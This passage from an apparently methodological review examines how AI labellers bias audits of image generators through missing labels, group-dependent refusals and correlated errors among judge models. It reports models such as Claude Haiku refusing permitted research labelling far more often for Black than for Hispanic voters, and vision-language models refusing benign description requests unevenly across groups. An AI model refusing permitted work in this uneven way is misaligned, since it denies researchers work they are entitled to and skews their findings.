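Letting a labeller decline addresses the main objection to forced choice, which is that it produces guesses. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues made models guess the gender of faceless workers, the models mostly guessed "male". An "unclear" option would keep such guesses out of the count, but it can introduce selection bias, because the labeller may decline more often for one group than for another. Suppose an image model draws 50 women and 50 men, and the labeller labels 30 of the women and 45 of the men, all correctly. Women are then 40% of the labelled people (30 of 75), although they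 are half of the people drawn.

If $p$ is the true share of women, and $c_w$ and $c_m$ are the labeller's coverage of women and men, the share of women among correctly labelled people is

$$m = \frac{p\,c_w}{p\,c_w + (1-p)\,c_m}$$

In any mixed set of pictures, this equals $p$ only when coverage is the same for both groups.

### Seven labellers on 6,000 pictures

Lyu and colleagues tested how labellers handle unclear pictures. They wrote 100 prompts about professions, personalities, activities, objects and places, such as "a photo of one real person who is a lawyer". Three image models each generated 20 pictures per prompt, 6,000 in all. Two annotators then labelled every picture male, female or "low quality", and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86. They used "low quality" when they could not determine the person's gender because the picture showed several people, nobody, or no visible face.

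| Image model | Men | Women | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 68.8% | 12.9% | 18.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 72.8% | 20.0% | 7.2% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 48.9% | 39.2% | 12.0% |
| All three | 63.5% | 24.0% | 12.5% |

An eighth of the pictures therefore had no determinable gender, even though every prompt asked for one real person.

To score bias, Lyu and colleagues took the difference between the numbers of men ($M_i$) and women ($W_i$) for each prompt $i$, divided it by their total, and averaged the results over all $N$ prompts:

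$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|M_i - W_i|}{M_i + W_i}$$

A score of 0 means an even split between men and women on every prompt, and a score of 1 means every prompt produced only men or only women. Based on the annotators' labels, Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.752, Stable Diffusion 3 0.730 and Dreamlike 0.631.

They then ran seven existing labellers on the same pictures. Two are variants of CLIP designed to leave out doubtful cases. CLIP-Prob drops a picture if a detector finds no face or if CLIP's probability for the chosen gender is below 90%. CLIP-Uncertain adds a third phrase for CLIP to choose from, "A photo of a person with an uncertain gender". MiVOLO is a classifier trained to label gender and age. The last row of the table is Lyu and colleagues' own labeller.

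| Labeller | Clear pictures labelled | Unclear pictures left out | Accuracy on labelled clear pictures | Error in Dreamlike's bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 0% | 95.5% | −4.9% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% | +27.0% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 78.3% | +13.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 96.6% | +4.9% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 91.6% | −5.9% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 94.0% | −2.9% |
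| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 95.8% | −5.6% |
| CLIP-Enhance | 97.5% | 82.9% | 97.1% | −0.5% |

CLIP-Prob had the highest accuracy of all but gave the worst bias scores. It scored Dreamlike at 0.801 instead of 0.631, and so ranked it above Stable Diffusion 3, at 0.794. It overstated the scores of the other two image models by about 9%.

BLIP-2 gave a gender for 62% of the unclear pictures and 64% of the clear ones, so a missing answer was almost useless as a sign that a picture was unclear. Face++ returned no labels for Stable Diffusion 3's pictures.

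MiVOLO's overall bias score for Stable Diffusion XL was only 0.9% too high, the smallest error of the seven. But its average error for individual prompts was larger than FairFace's, at 0.158 compared with 0.092 on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). Some of MiVOLO's errors evidently cancelled out in the overall score. An auditor who wanted to know which professions a model stereotypes would do better with FairFace.

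### Why dropping pictures raised the bias score

Lyu and colleagues attribute CLIP-Prob's result to the clear pictures it discarded, more than 4,200 of about 5,250. It kept only three or four per prompt, and so small a sample would raise the score even if CLIP-Prob had discarded pictures at random and labelled the rest perfectly.

The reason is that small samples tend to be more lopsided. Suppose an image model is equally likely to draw a woman or a man each time. Chance alone gives it an average score of 0.18 with 20 pictures per prompt and 0.38 with four, because four pictures often split three to one or four to zero. Chance doesn't affect a prompt that produces only men, since any four of its pictures also show only men. The effect is therefore largest for the image model with the most mixed prompts, Dreamlike, whose score CLIP-Prob overstated most.

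Chance could explain much of the 27%, so the figure is not good evidence that CLIP-Prob tends to drop one gender more than the other. An auditor could reduce the small-sample effect by generating more pictures per prompt, but that would not help if the labeller really dropped women more often than men.

### The improved labeller and its reference labels

CLIP-Enhance combines the parts that worked best in these tests:

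1. A face detector removes pictures with no clear face.
2. A second detector draws a box around each person, and the program removes the picture if the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest.
3. The program crops the picture to the main person.
4. CLIP labels that person's gender.

CLIP-Enhance's bias scores were within 1.3% of the annotators' for all three image models. Its first two steps check only whether there is one clear person to label, and don't use CLIP's confidence about gender. This probably explains why it could leave out most of the unclear pictures and still label nearly all the clear ones. Lyu and colleagues tested it on the same 6,000 pictures they had used to find errors and guide the design, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

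The reference labels also limit what the test can establish. The annotators had a category for other cases, such as non-binary people, but judging by the published shares, it contained no pictures. If the two annotators could not agree on a person's gender, the picture was labelled "low quality", as were pictures of empty rooms. The accuracy figures therefore cover only people whom the annotators eventually agreed were male or female. If an image model started to draw more androgynous people, this procedure would discard those pictures as low quality, and the bias score might not change.

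### Names that language models leave unlabelled

Pipal and colleagues studied missing labels for names in three datasets. The first was a sample of 10,000 Chinese given names in Latin letters, many of which both women and men use. Records of about 30 million company shareholders showed how often each name belonged to a woman. Genderize.io labelled 79.3% of the names, and its labels matched the majority gender for 70.4% of those. Haiku labelled only 8.2% of the names, and its labels matched for 85.1% of those.

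Haiku's 15-point lead came from which names it labelled. On the 735 names that both tools labelled, each agreed with the majority gender 85.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Genderize.io on the names they both labelled, at 87.7% to 80.9%, but Gemini labelled only 28.4% of the sample.

The second set was the North Carolina voters. The table covers the 17,998 who reported one of the four races the tools can return. Qwen is a small open language model, and pyethnicity is a neural network trained on voter files.

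| Tool | Coverage | Accuracy among labelled | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| WRU with detailed addresses | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Here too, Haiku labelled the easier names. On the voters Haiku labelled, pyethnicity was right 90.0% of the time, slightly more often than Haiku. When Pipal and colleagues used pyethnicity to label only the half of the voters it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

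Haiku's coverage differed greatly by race. It labelled 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 33% of White voters and 25% of Black voters. In the full sample of 19,998, which includes the voters outside the four categories, 25% were Black, but only 9.7% of Haiku's labels were "Black". Even if every label had been right, Black voters would have made up only 12.8% of the people it labelled. Missing labels therefore account for about 12 points of the 15-point gap, and wrong labels for the other three.

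The wording of the request strongly affected how many voters received labels. In a trial on 200 voters, the standard request produced labels for 50%, while asking for "ethnic or cultural background" produced labels for 1%. Explaining that the labels were for research raised coverage to 82%, but accuracy among labelled voters fell from 80% to 61%. In another trial, adding the voter's county lowered coverage from 54% to 31%, although the county is a useful clue. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the request then looked more like a question about an identifiable person.

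The third set was 300 authors cited in political science journals. A research assistant tried to infer each author's race from public profiles but could not determine it for 63 of them, so human reference labels can be missing too. Haiku was correct for 89.5% of the authors it labelled, and WRU for 80.3%. But the sample was chosen to include many hard cases. When the results were weighted to represent all the cited authors, the two were almost equally accurate, at 94.3% for Haiku and 94.6% for WRU, and each labelled about two thirds of the authors.

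### Splitting the error in a gap

The North Carolina voter file also records party and age, so Pipal and colleagues could compare the gaps estimated from labels with the true ones. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 percentage points. When each tool assigned voters to a single group, the estimated gap was too small by between 36% (Haiku) and 65% (Qwen).

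BIRDiE uses BISG's probabilities instead of labels, and its main version estimated the gap to within three points of the true value. BIRDiE was less reliable when it estimated separate rates for each county, and its estimates were off by up to 12 points when the probabilities came from surnames alone.

Missing labels did much more damage to the age gap. To measure how much, write $\Delta$ for the true gap between White and Black voters and $\hat{\Delta}$ for the gap according to the tool's labels. Let $\Delta_S$ be the gap among only the voters the tool labelled, calculated from the race they reported themselves. Subtracting $\Delta_S$ and adding it back changes nothing, so

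$$\hat{\Delta} - \Delta = \underbrace{(\hat{\Delta} - \Delta_S)}_{\text{misclassification}} + \underbrace{(\Delta_S - \Delta)}_{\text{selection}}$$

The first bracket compares wrong labels with right ones for the same people. The second compares the labelled people with everyone, using right labels for both groups.

White voters were 54.4 years old on average and Black voters 50.1, so the true gap was 4.3 years. Among the voters Haiku labelled, the gap was 8.7 years using self-reported race and 10.3 years using Haiku's labels. Haiku therefore overstated the gap by 6.0 years, of which 4.4 came from leaving some voters unlabelled and 1.6 from misclassification.

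Nearly all the selection by age came from Black voters. Judging by the published averages, the Black voters Haiku labelled had an average age of about 46, four years younger than Black voters as a whole, while the White voters it labelled were about as old as other White voters. Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 47.5 for those it explicitly refused to classify. Younger people may be more likely to have distinctive first names, which would make their race easier to label, but Pipal and colleagues could not test this explanation.

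A correction based on a confusion matrix can't fix this kind of error. It can give labelled Black voters more weight to make up for the missing ones, but the average age of the labelled voters would still be about 46.

The same missing labels had little effect on the estimated party gap. Selection accounted for only about 4 of the 19 points by which Haiku understated the gap, because the Black voters it left unlabelled were about as likely to be Democrats as other Black voters. An auditor therefore has to test for selection separately for each outcome, which requires some people whose true race is known.

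### Refusals that depend on who is in the picture

Vision-language models can also refuse at different rates for different groups. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) gave six models ten generated pictures of people from each of five groups. They used ten requests, such as "Describe this person" and "What kind of personality might this person have?", and collected ten answers to each. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often, and more for some groups than others.

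| Group shown | Qwen2-VL refused | Phi-3.5-Vision refused |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| Black | 35.4% | 54.4% |

None of the requests asked for a race or gender label, so these are not the refusal rates an auditor would see. If Qwen2-VL refused this often when labelling race, an even mix of Asian and Black people would come out as 43% Asian, again with no wrong labels. With only ten pictures per group, a few odd ones could also produce a difference of this size. But the differences persisted when Liao and colleagues repeated the test with ten real photographs per group.

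Newer models can behave similarly. *Hearsay* (2026) asked models for medical diagnoses without giving them the image to diagnose. For six of nine combinations of model and image type, the chance of a refusal depended on the patient's demographic description. The link was strongest for a Claude model asked about skin conditions, with a Cramér's V of 0.92 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

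Researchers who test vision-language models for bias can sometimes avoid refusals by not asking about the person in the picture. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) supplied a picture as information about the user and asked for something unrelated, such as a story or an exam answer. No model refused, whereas earlier benchmarks had drawn many refusals. Auditors can't do the same with a model used for labelling, because they have to ask it about the person.

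### Retrying and discarding

The BiasIG pipeline of Luo and colleagues retries unlabelled pictures before discarding them. Retrying helps only if refusals vary by chance, and Haiku's hardly vary. When Pipal and colleagues repeated 200 requests, 101 of Haiku's 103 missing labels were missing again. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) repeated image-editing requests five times and found that Gemini refused less often than GPT but more consistently.

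Even when refusals vary between attempts, retrying once reduces selection bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose half the people are women, and on each attempt the labeller answers for 50% of women and 80% of men. Women then make up 38% of the people labelled after one attempt and 44% after two.

Retrying can also reintroduce forced guesses. Suppose that for a figure with no visible gender, the labeller answers "unknown" 70% of the time and "male" 30%. If the pipeline repeats the question once after "unknown" but not after "male", the figure has a 51% chance of being labelled male. An auditor who wants several answers should ask the question a fixed number of times for every picture and count "unknown" like any other answer.

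Some audits discard pictures without trying to label them again. *Beyond Content* (2025) had three vision-language models answer "male", "female" or "neither" for each picture, and required at least two of them to agree. It recorded disagreements as "neither" and left all "neither" pictures out of its gender shares. The shares therefore exclude pictures of androgynous people in the same way as pictures of empty rooms.

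An auditor can also replace the discarded pictures. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), an audit of hospital professions, the researchers labelled the pictures themselves and generated new ones to replace any that showed nobody or both a man and a woman. The paper reports that they replaced only 68 of 15,000, so readers can tell that the replacements barely affect the overall result. Replacing the 18.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures that were undetermined could affect the result much more.

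### Filling the gaps with a second labeller

When one labeller leaves some cases out, an auditor can send them to another that labels everyone. Pipal and colleagues used pyethnicity to label the voters Haiku had left unlabelled. This changed the estimated age gap from 6.0 years too large to 0.1 years too small.

Using pyethnicity to label the voters Haiku had left unlabelled made the estimate of the party gap worse. Haiku alone had understated the gap by 19 points, and the combination understated it by 26. The second labeller also makes mistakes, and it makes them more often on the cases the first left unlabelled. Pyethnicity was right about 90.0% of the voters Haiku had labelled but only 66.6% of those Haiku had not. Overall, the combination was 78.1% accurate, slightly below the 78.5% of pyethnicity alone.

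A missing label can also be evidence of a person's race. Haiku left 75% of Black voters unlabelled but 18% of Hispanic voters, so a missing label raises the odds that a voter is Black rather than Hispanic. Pipal and colleagues used each of Haiku's answers, including the type of non-answer, to update BISG's probabilities. The most likely race was then right for 78.3% of voters, up from 74.1%. But the method needs a sample of people with known race to estimate how often each group gets each answer, and it did not clearly improve BIRDiE's estimates of the two gaps.

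### Reporting "undetermined" as a result

Voters reported their own race, so a correct label exists even when Haiku doesn't give one. But a generated figure seen from behind may have no gender that viewers could agree on. A second labeller can't recover a label for such an image, and "undetermined" is then a finding about what the image model draws.

The figures for Stable Diffusion XL would then be 69% men, 13% women and 18% undetermined, and readers could work out how much the unclear pictures might matter. Even if every undetermined picture were counted as a woman, women would make up only 31% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL and 27% of those from Stable Diffusion 3, so both models produce mostly men however the unclear pictures are counted. For Dreamlike, the share of women could be anywhere from 39% to 51%, so whether its output looks balanced could depend on how the unclear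 pictures are counted.

The auditor should report the share of images left undetermined for each prompt as well as overall, since some prompts produce images with hidden faces more often than others. It also helps to count separately the images of nobody, images of several people, images of one unclear person, and refusals by the labeller, because the first three are results of the image model and refusals are results of the labeller.

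Accuracy tests also need to report how often a labeller gives no usable answer. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* lists this rate next to each labeller's accuracy. FairFace gave no usable race label for 2.5% of faces because it put them in categories outside the audit's list of four. The test used only pictures in which a detector had found the expected number of faces, so the rate may be higher on unfiltered pictures.

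### Bounds

Where a true label exists but is missing, the auditor can calculate the lowest and highest results that the missing cases allow. If coverage is $c$ and a share $m$ of the labelled cases belongs to a group, the group's share of all cases lies between

$$c\,m \quad \text{and} \quad c\,m + (1-c)$$

The lower figure is the group's share if none of the unlabelled cases belong to it, and the upper figure is its share if all of them do. The range is as wide as the share of missing labels, however many cases the auditor collects. In *Beyond the Prompt*, 99.5% of cases have labels, so the range is half a percentage point wide.

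For Haiku, the range is too wide to be much use. It labelled 49.0% of the 19,998 voters and called 9.7% of those Black, so the Black share could be anywhere from 4.8% to 55.8%. That range includes the true figure of 25%, but also almost any figure an auditor might have guessed beforehand. It does show that the 9.7% is not an estimate of the Black share of the sample.

Bounds like these allow for missing labels but not for wrong ones. Gemini labelled 89.6% of the same voters, which gives a much narrower range of 14.4% to 24.8%. The true share is just outside that range because Gemini labelled more than a third of the Black voters White.

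## When the labelling model and the audited model share their errors

Even a complete set of labels can mislead if the labeller makes the same mistakes as the audited model. Suppose both associate hard hats with men. When the image model draws a builder whose gender is unclear, the labeller will probably label the figure a man, so the audit will exaggerate how many men the model draws. Shared mistakes can also hide a failure. If an auditor asks for a Southeast Asian woman, the image model may draw someone whom most viewers would call East Asian. A labeller with the same confusion will label her Southeast Asian, and the audit will wrongly count the image as correct.

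An audit can become circular in at least five ways:

1. One model does both jobs, or one developer made both models.
2. The labeller and the audited model share training data or a component.
3. The auditor checks the labeller on generated pictures and treats the prompts as the correct labels.
4. A developer tunes a debiasing method with the same classifier that later scores it.
5. The auditor takes agreement among similar labellers as proof that they are right.

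### One developer on both sides

In the University of Virginia audit, Google's Gemini labelled pictures made by Google's Imagen. The two models may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes, but the best evidence on shared mistakes comes from language models answering exam questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

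They then used some of the models as judges. A judge marked another model's answer right whenever it matched the judge's own, so a shared mistake counted as a correct answer. For example, a judge might be right on 80% of questions and a weaker model on 60%, all of which the judge also gets right. Both are then wrong on 20% of the questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks another 12% of answers right, and the weaker model's measured accuracy rises to 72%. A model better than the judge gets too low a score. If it is right on 90% of questions, including all those the judge gets right, and gives the judge's wrong answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, its measured accuracy is 86%.

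The judges in the study inflated the scores of weaker models and marked down stronger ones, and some scored models from their own developer especially generously. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other traits, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by only about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. Accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different developers, so choosing a labeller from another company removes only part of the problem.

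This mechanism applies most directly when the audited model also assigns labels, such as a vision-language model being tested on how well it recognises gender. An image generator produces pictures and does not label them, so it can share a stereotype with the labelling model without the two ever assigning the same label to the same image.

### CLIP as component and labeller

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder to turn a prompt into the numbers that guide image generation. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, used a version in which CLIP also guides the generation directly. They replaced one word of a prompt at a time and had CLIP label the pictures male or female. For "a respected doctor at the hospital", CLIP labelled 16% of the pictures female, and replacing "doctor" raised this to 53%. They acknowledge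 that CLIP might be biased as a labeller because the generator uses it too, but report that they checked for this bias and did not find it.

*Bias Begets Bias* (2024) tested CLIP as a judge of how well a picture fits its prompt. Pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than pictures of female ones for the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". An image model that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would therefore score over 5% higher than a balanced one. An auditor who used this score to check picture quality would reward the stereotype.

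Labelling gender is easier than judging fit, and CLIP does it very well when the face is clear. A change of 37 percentage points, like the one for "doctor", is too large to be explained by CLIP's labelling errors unless many of the figures had no visible gender. For the smaller effects in that study, chance is probably a bigger problem than labelling errors. The shares for the altered prompts are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each prompt had only about 15 pictures.

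Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used CLIP on both sides of a comparison. They wanted to know whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its training pictures. CLIP labelled training pictures and generated pictures for 62 occupations, and they dropped any picture for which its probability was below 90%. If $T$ is the percentage of women in the training pictures for an occupation and $G$ the percentage in the generated ones, the amplification is

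$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

Women were about 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the generated ones, so the model amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.6 points. Much of this came from the captions. People often write "female mechanic" but seldom "male mechanic", whereas the test prompts never mentioned gender. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the generated pictures only with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, the average fell to 4.4 points.

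Using one labeller for both sets removes from the comparison only the errors that are equally common in photographs and generated pictures. If women were a quarter of both sets, CLIP could create 4.4 points of amplification by missing about 17% of the women in the generated pictures and none in the photographs. That seems unlikely for clear faces, since Teo and colleagues found that CLIP missed only 0.2% of the women in Stable Diffusion's pictures. But the 4.4 points are an average over occupations, and uniforms and equipment could make the errors larger for some.

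### Similar labels for training data and outputs

Developers train image models on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million figures in it. For gender, three vision-language models first labelled three million figures female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers kept 100,000 figures, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole collection.

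The classifier matched 97.2% of the gender labels in its test set, but those labels came from the same three models. Its accuracy was 95% and 90% on two data sets from other researchers. Two people labelled 648 of the pictures and found no cases where the classifier had confused men and women. They found that it sometimes assigned a gender, apparently based on clothing, to people who were mostly hidden.

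The researchers used these labels to test how far training data accounts for a model's bias. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and calculated the share of women for each word in the training pictures and in pictures from Stable Diffusion. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's shares ($R^2$ = 0.64, a correlation of 0.80). InternVL3-2B labelled the generated pictures, and it was also one of the three models whose labels had trained the classifier for the training pictures.

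Similar labelling on both sides could inflate this link. Write $X$ and $Y$ for the true shares of women in the training pictures and the outputs, and $e$ and $f$ for the labelling errors in those shares. The covariance of the measured shares is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y) + \mathrm{Cov}(X,f) + \mathrm{Cov}(e,Y) + \mathrm{Cov}(e,f)$$

Unrelated errors weaken the link because they add nothing to this sum and make the measured shares noisier. But if both labellers call a partly hidden sailor a man because of the uniform, $e$ and $f$ rise and fall together from word to word, which strengthens the link.

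The errors might not have to be very large to raise the correlation. Suppose the true correlation were 0.70 ($R^2$ = 0.49), the true shares had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the errors were identical on both sides. If the errors were unrelated to the true shares, they would need a standard deviation of about 18 points to raise the correlation to 0.80. If they followed stereotypes, and so had a correlation of 0.7 with the true shares, a standard deviation of about 7 points would be enough.

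Errors of 7 points are plausible for divers and firefighters, but probably not for most words, given the human check. The study also provides evidence that does not involve labelling any outputs. The researchers measured how closely CLIP models trained on LAION-400M associate each word with pictures of women or men, and compared this with the shares in the training data. $R^2$ was 0.71 with pictures from their own labelled set, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other data sets.

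Girrbach and colleagues say the figure is higher because those pictures resemble CLIP's training data, though the shared labels may also have contributed. Even 0.57 is a strong link, so the data do seem to explain much of the bias, but the headline range of 60–70% may be somewhat too high.

### Prompts as the correct labels

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, by Sambandham and Schön, introduces a method for making the people in a single picture more diverse. All the paper's race and gender figures come from FairFace. To check FairFace, they asked two image models for groups such as "three Black women" and used the prompt as the correct label for each of the 1,832 faces. FairFace matched the prompt on race for 95.7% of the faces, and DeepFace for 87.7%.

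A match rate of 96% can arise in very different ways:

- The image model always draws the group named, and the labeller misreads 4% of the faces.
- The labeller is perfect, and the image model draws the wrong group 4% of the time.
- The image model draws the wrong group 10% of the time, and the labeller makes the same mistake about six in every ten of those faces. It then misreads 6% of all the faces, and its errors raise its score.

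The check does show that FairFace can usually tell apart the faces these image models draw for White, Black, Asian and Indian people. It is also reasonable evidence that DeepFace is the weaker labeller. Both labelled the same pictures, so when an image model failed to follow a prompt, that would usually count as an error for both. CLIP did no better on race than FairFace, which predates it, even though both image models use CLIP text encoders, which might have given CLIP an unfair advantage.

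The check can't show whether viewers would agree with the labels. It also doesn't show how well FairFace performs on the faces it labels in the rest of the study, which either come from prompts that name no group, and so may be less typical, or have been altered by the debiasing method. The check doesn't cover Latino or Middle Eastern people either, because the list of categories leaves them out.

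Human labels avoid most of these problems. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) compared CLIP's gender labels for generated pictures with human annotation, to find pictures that did not show the gender requested. CLIP's labels closely matched the human ones. Because the annotators looked at the pictures, this result does not depend on the image model having followed the prompt.

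### Tuning a method on the classifier that scores it

Sambandham and Schön also used automatic labels to choose the settings for their method, which assigns a race and gender to each person in a picture, then steers that person's part of the picture towards the assigned group. They tried several steering strengths and measured picture quality and how often the label matched the assignment. The finished method, again scored by FairFace, raised the diversity score within pictures from 0.524 to 0.794 (out of a maximum of 1) on the image model FLUX.

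This kind of tuning can favour faces that FairFace labels Indian, for example, whether or not people would see them that way. The risk is fairly small here because the researchers chose only a handful of settings and didn't always take the ones with the highest match rates. One setting gave a match rate of 76.7% on race, but they chose another with 70.8% because it preserved the picture better. A method that adjusted millions of a model's parameters to get the intended labels from FairFace could exploit its errors far more.

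In an online study, 65 participants also compared pictures from the new method with unsteered ones, and chose the new method's as more diverse in 88.5% of judgements. The improvement is therefore visible to people as well as measurable with FairFace. But the participants' choices don't establish how large it is, or whether the groups are as balanced as FairFace's labels suggest.

### Agreement as proof

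Sambandham and Schön also compared the labels of FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.94 for race. They call this comparison an "independent check" on the accuracy results.

The classifiers agree more than they would if their errors were independent. If the four groups were equally common and the classifiers erred independently, their accuracies would imply an alpha of only about 0.8 to 0.9, depending on how the calculation treats faces without a usable label. The classifiers therefore seem to have given labels that differ from the prompts on many of the same faces. They may share mistakes, or the image models may have drawn people who didn't match the prompts and all three classifiers may have labelled them correctly. Distinguishing these explanations would require labels for those faces from another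 source.

### Is evaluation by another model always circular?

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar argue for a much more general claim. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) hold that when one language model evaluates another, the justification is "circular by construction", however good the models are. Their argument concerns agents, which are programs in which a language model calls on tools, and it has three premises:

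1. The system treats the outputs of the agent and of its tools as the same kind of statement.
2. It accepts whatever a tool returns as an observation, even if the tool is another language model.
3. It decides how firmly to assert a statement partly on the basis of statements that language models have generated.

If the agent passes one of its claims to a second language model through a tool, and the second model's output is that the claim is correct, the system records that output as an observation, by the second premise. By the third premise, the output then raises the status of the original claim. But nobody has observed anything new, because the output is just another generated statement. A more capable second model would only produce a better-written statement.

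An unchecked audit fits the second and third premises quite well. The auditor enters DeepFace's labels in a table as if they were measurements, then uses them to conclude that an image model is biased. The first premise fits less well, because a picture isn't a statement. Like a camera or a thermometer, the labeller takes input from outside itself, and its label usually changes if the picture changes.

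The argument also includes a step from "the same kind of statement" to "the same kind of process", but two models can both produce labels and still make different mistakes. In the tests by Atabuzzaman and Thomas, even two models that shared an image encoder and a training procedure mislabelled Latino faces in different ways.

Reference labels from an outside source can remove this circularity. If people label 500 of the pictures, the auditor has new observations from which to estimate the labelling model's error rates. The second premise then no longer holds, because the auditor treats each of the model's labels as a reading with a known chance of error. This is consistent with the paper, since Romanchuk and Bondar limit their theorem to systems that satisfy all three premises and distinguish tools that observe the world, such as sensors and databases, from tools that generate statements.

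The reference labels have to come from a source independent of the models. For the reasons above, prompts and the consensus of other models don't qualify. Human annotators may share some of the models' stereotypes, but this matters less when the label is meant to record how viewers perceive a picture.

### How many judges is three judges worth?

When auditors don't have a full set of outside labels, they often add more labellers. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the labellers' errors, which is 1 if two labellers are wrong on exactly the same cases and 0 if one labeller's errors give no information about the other's.

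If $n$ judges have equally variable errors, with variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has an error correlation of $r$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

For independent judges the bracket equals 1, so the variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of judges is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

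*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applies this formula to language models that choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on about 91–93% of 400 pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The three therefore count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more models with similarly correlated errors would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 1.8 here.

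Using models from different providers did not reduce the correlation between their errors. It averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies (including pairings with Google's Gemini) and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, and a panel of 11 judges of both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But this mixed panel wasn't always more accurate. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

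Ignoring the correlation also makes results look more certain than they are. In one set of simulated comparisons with ten small judges, a test that counted every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair of answers once. For the same reason, labels from three labellers on 1,000 pictures are not 3,000 independent observations.

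Errors in the reference labels might explain part of the 0.56. Suppose 4% of the reference labels were wrong and all three judges judged those pairs correctly. All three would be marked wrong on the same pairs. If each was also wrong on another 4% of the pairs, independently of the others, their measured error correlation would still be about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that adding errors to the reference labels barely changed the correlation among the small judges, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels mattered much less. An auditor who measures error correlation on race labels needs to be especially careful about this, since people often disagree about race too.

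Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that using models of different design gave little protection against shared errors. They had language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text, grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the models' errors were independent. Part of this agreement may come from human raters following conventions that the written criteria didn't mention.

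Two labellers can also share errors because the cases are hard, even if the labellers are not especially alike. Both may misread a face in deep shadow because nobody could read it. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated how often two models would both fail on questions of a given difficulty if their errors were independent. If each model fails on 10% of such questions, both should fail on 1%. If both fail on 6% instead, the excess is five percentage points. The method gives more weight to an excess on easy questions.

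Among 18 models from six families, a larger excess was associated with a greater tendency to approve another model's wrong answers (correlation about 0.5). Giving less weight to dependent judges raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote.

### A second model from another family

Some evidence favours checking one model with another from a different family. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B factual questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain answer. A second model then read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows how often that answer was right for each type of cue.

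| Second model | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Distraction | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 66.5% | 95.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 82.8% | 94.0% | 64.0% |
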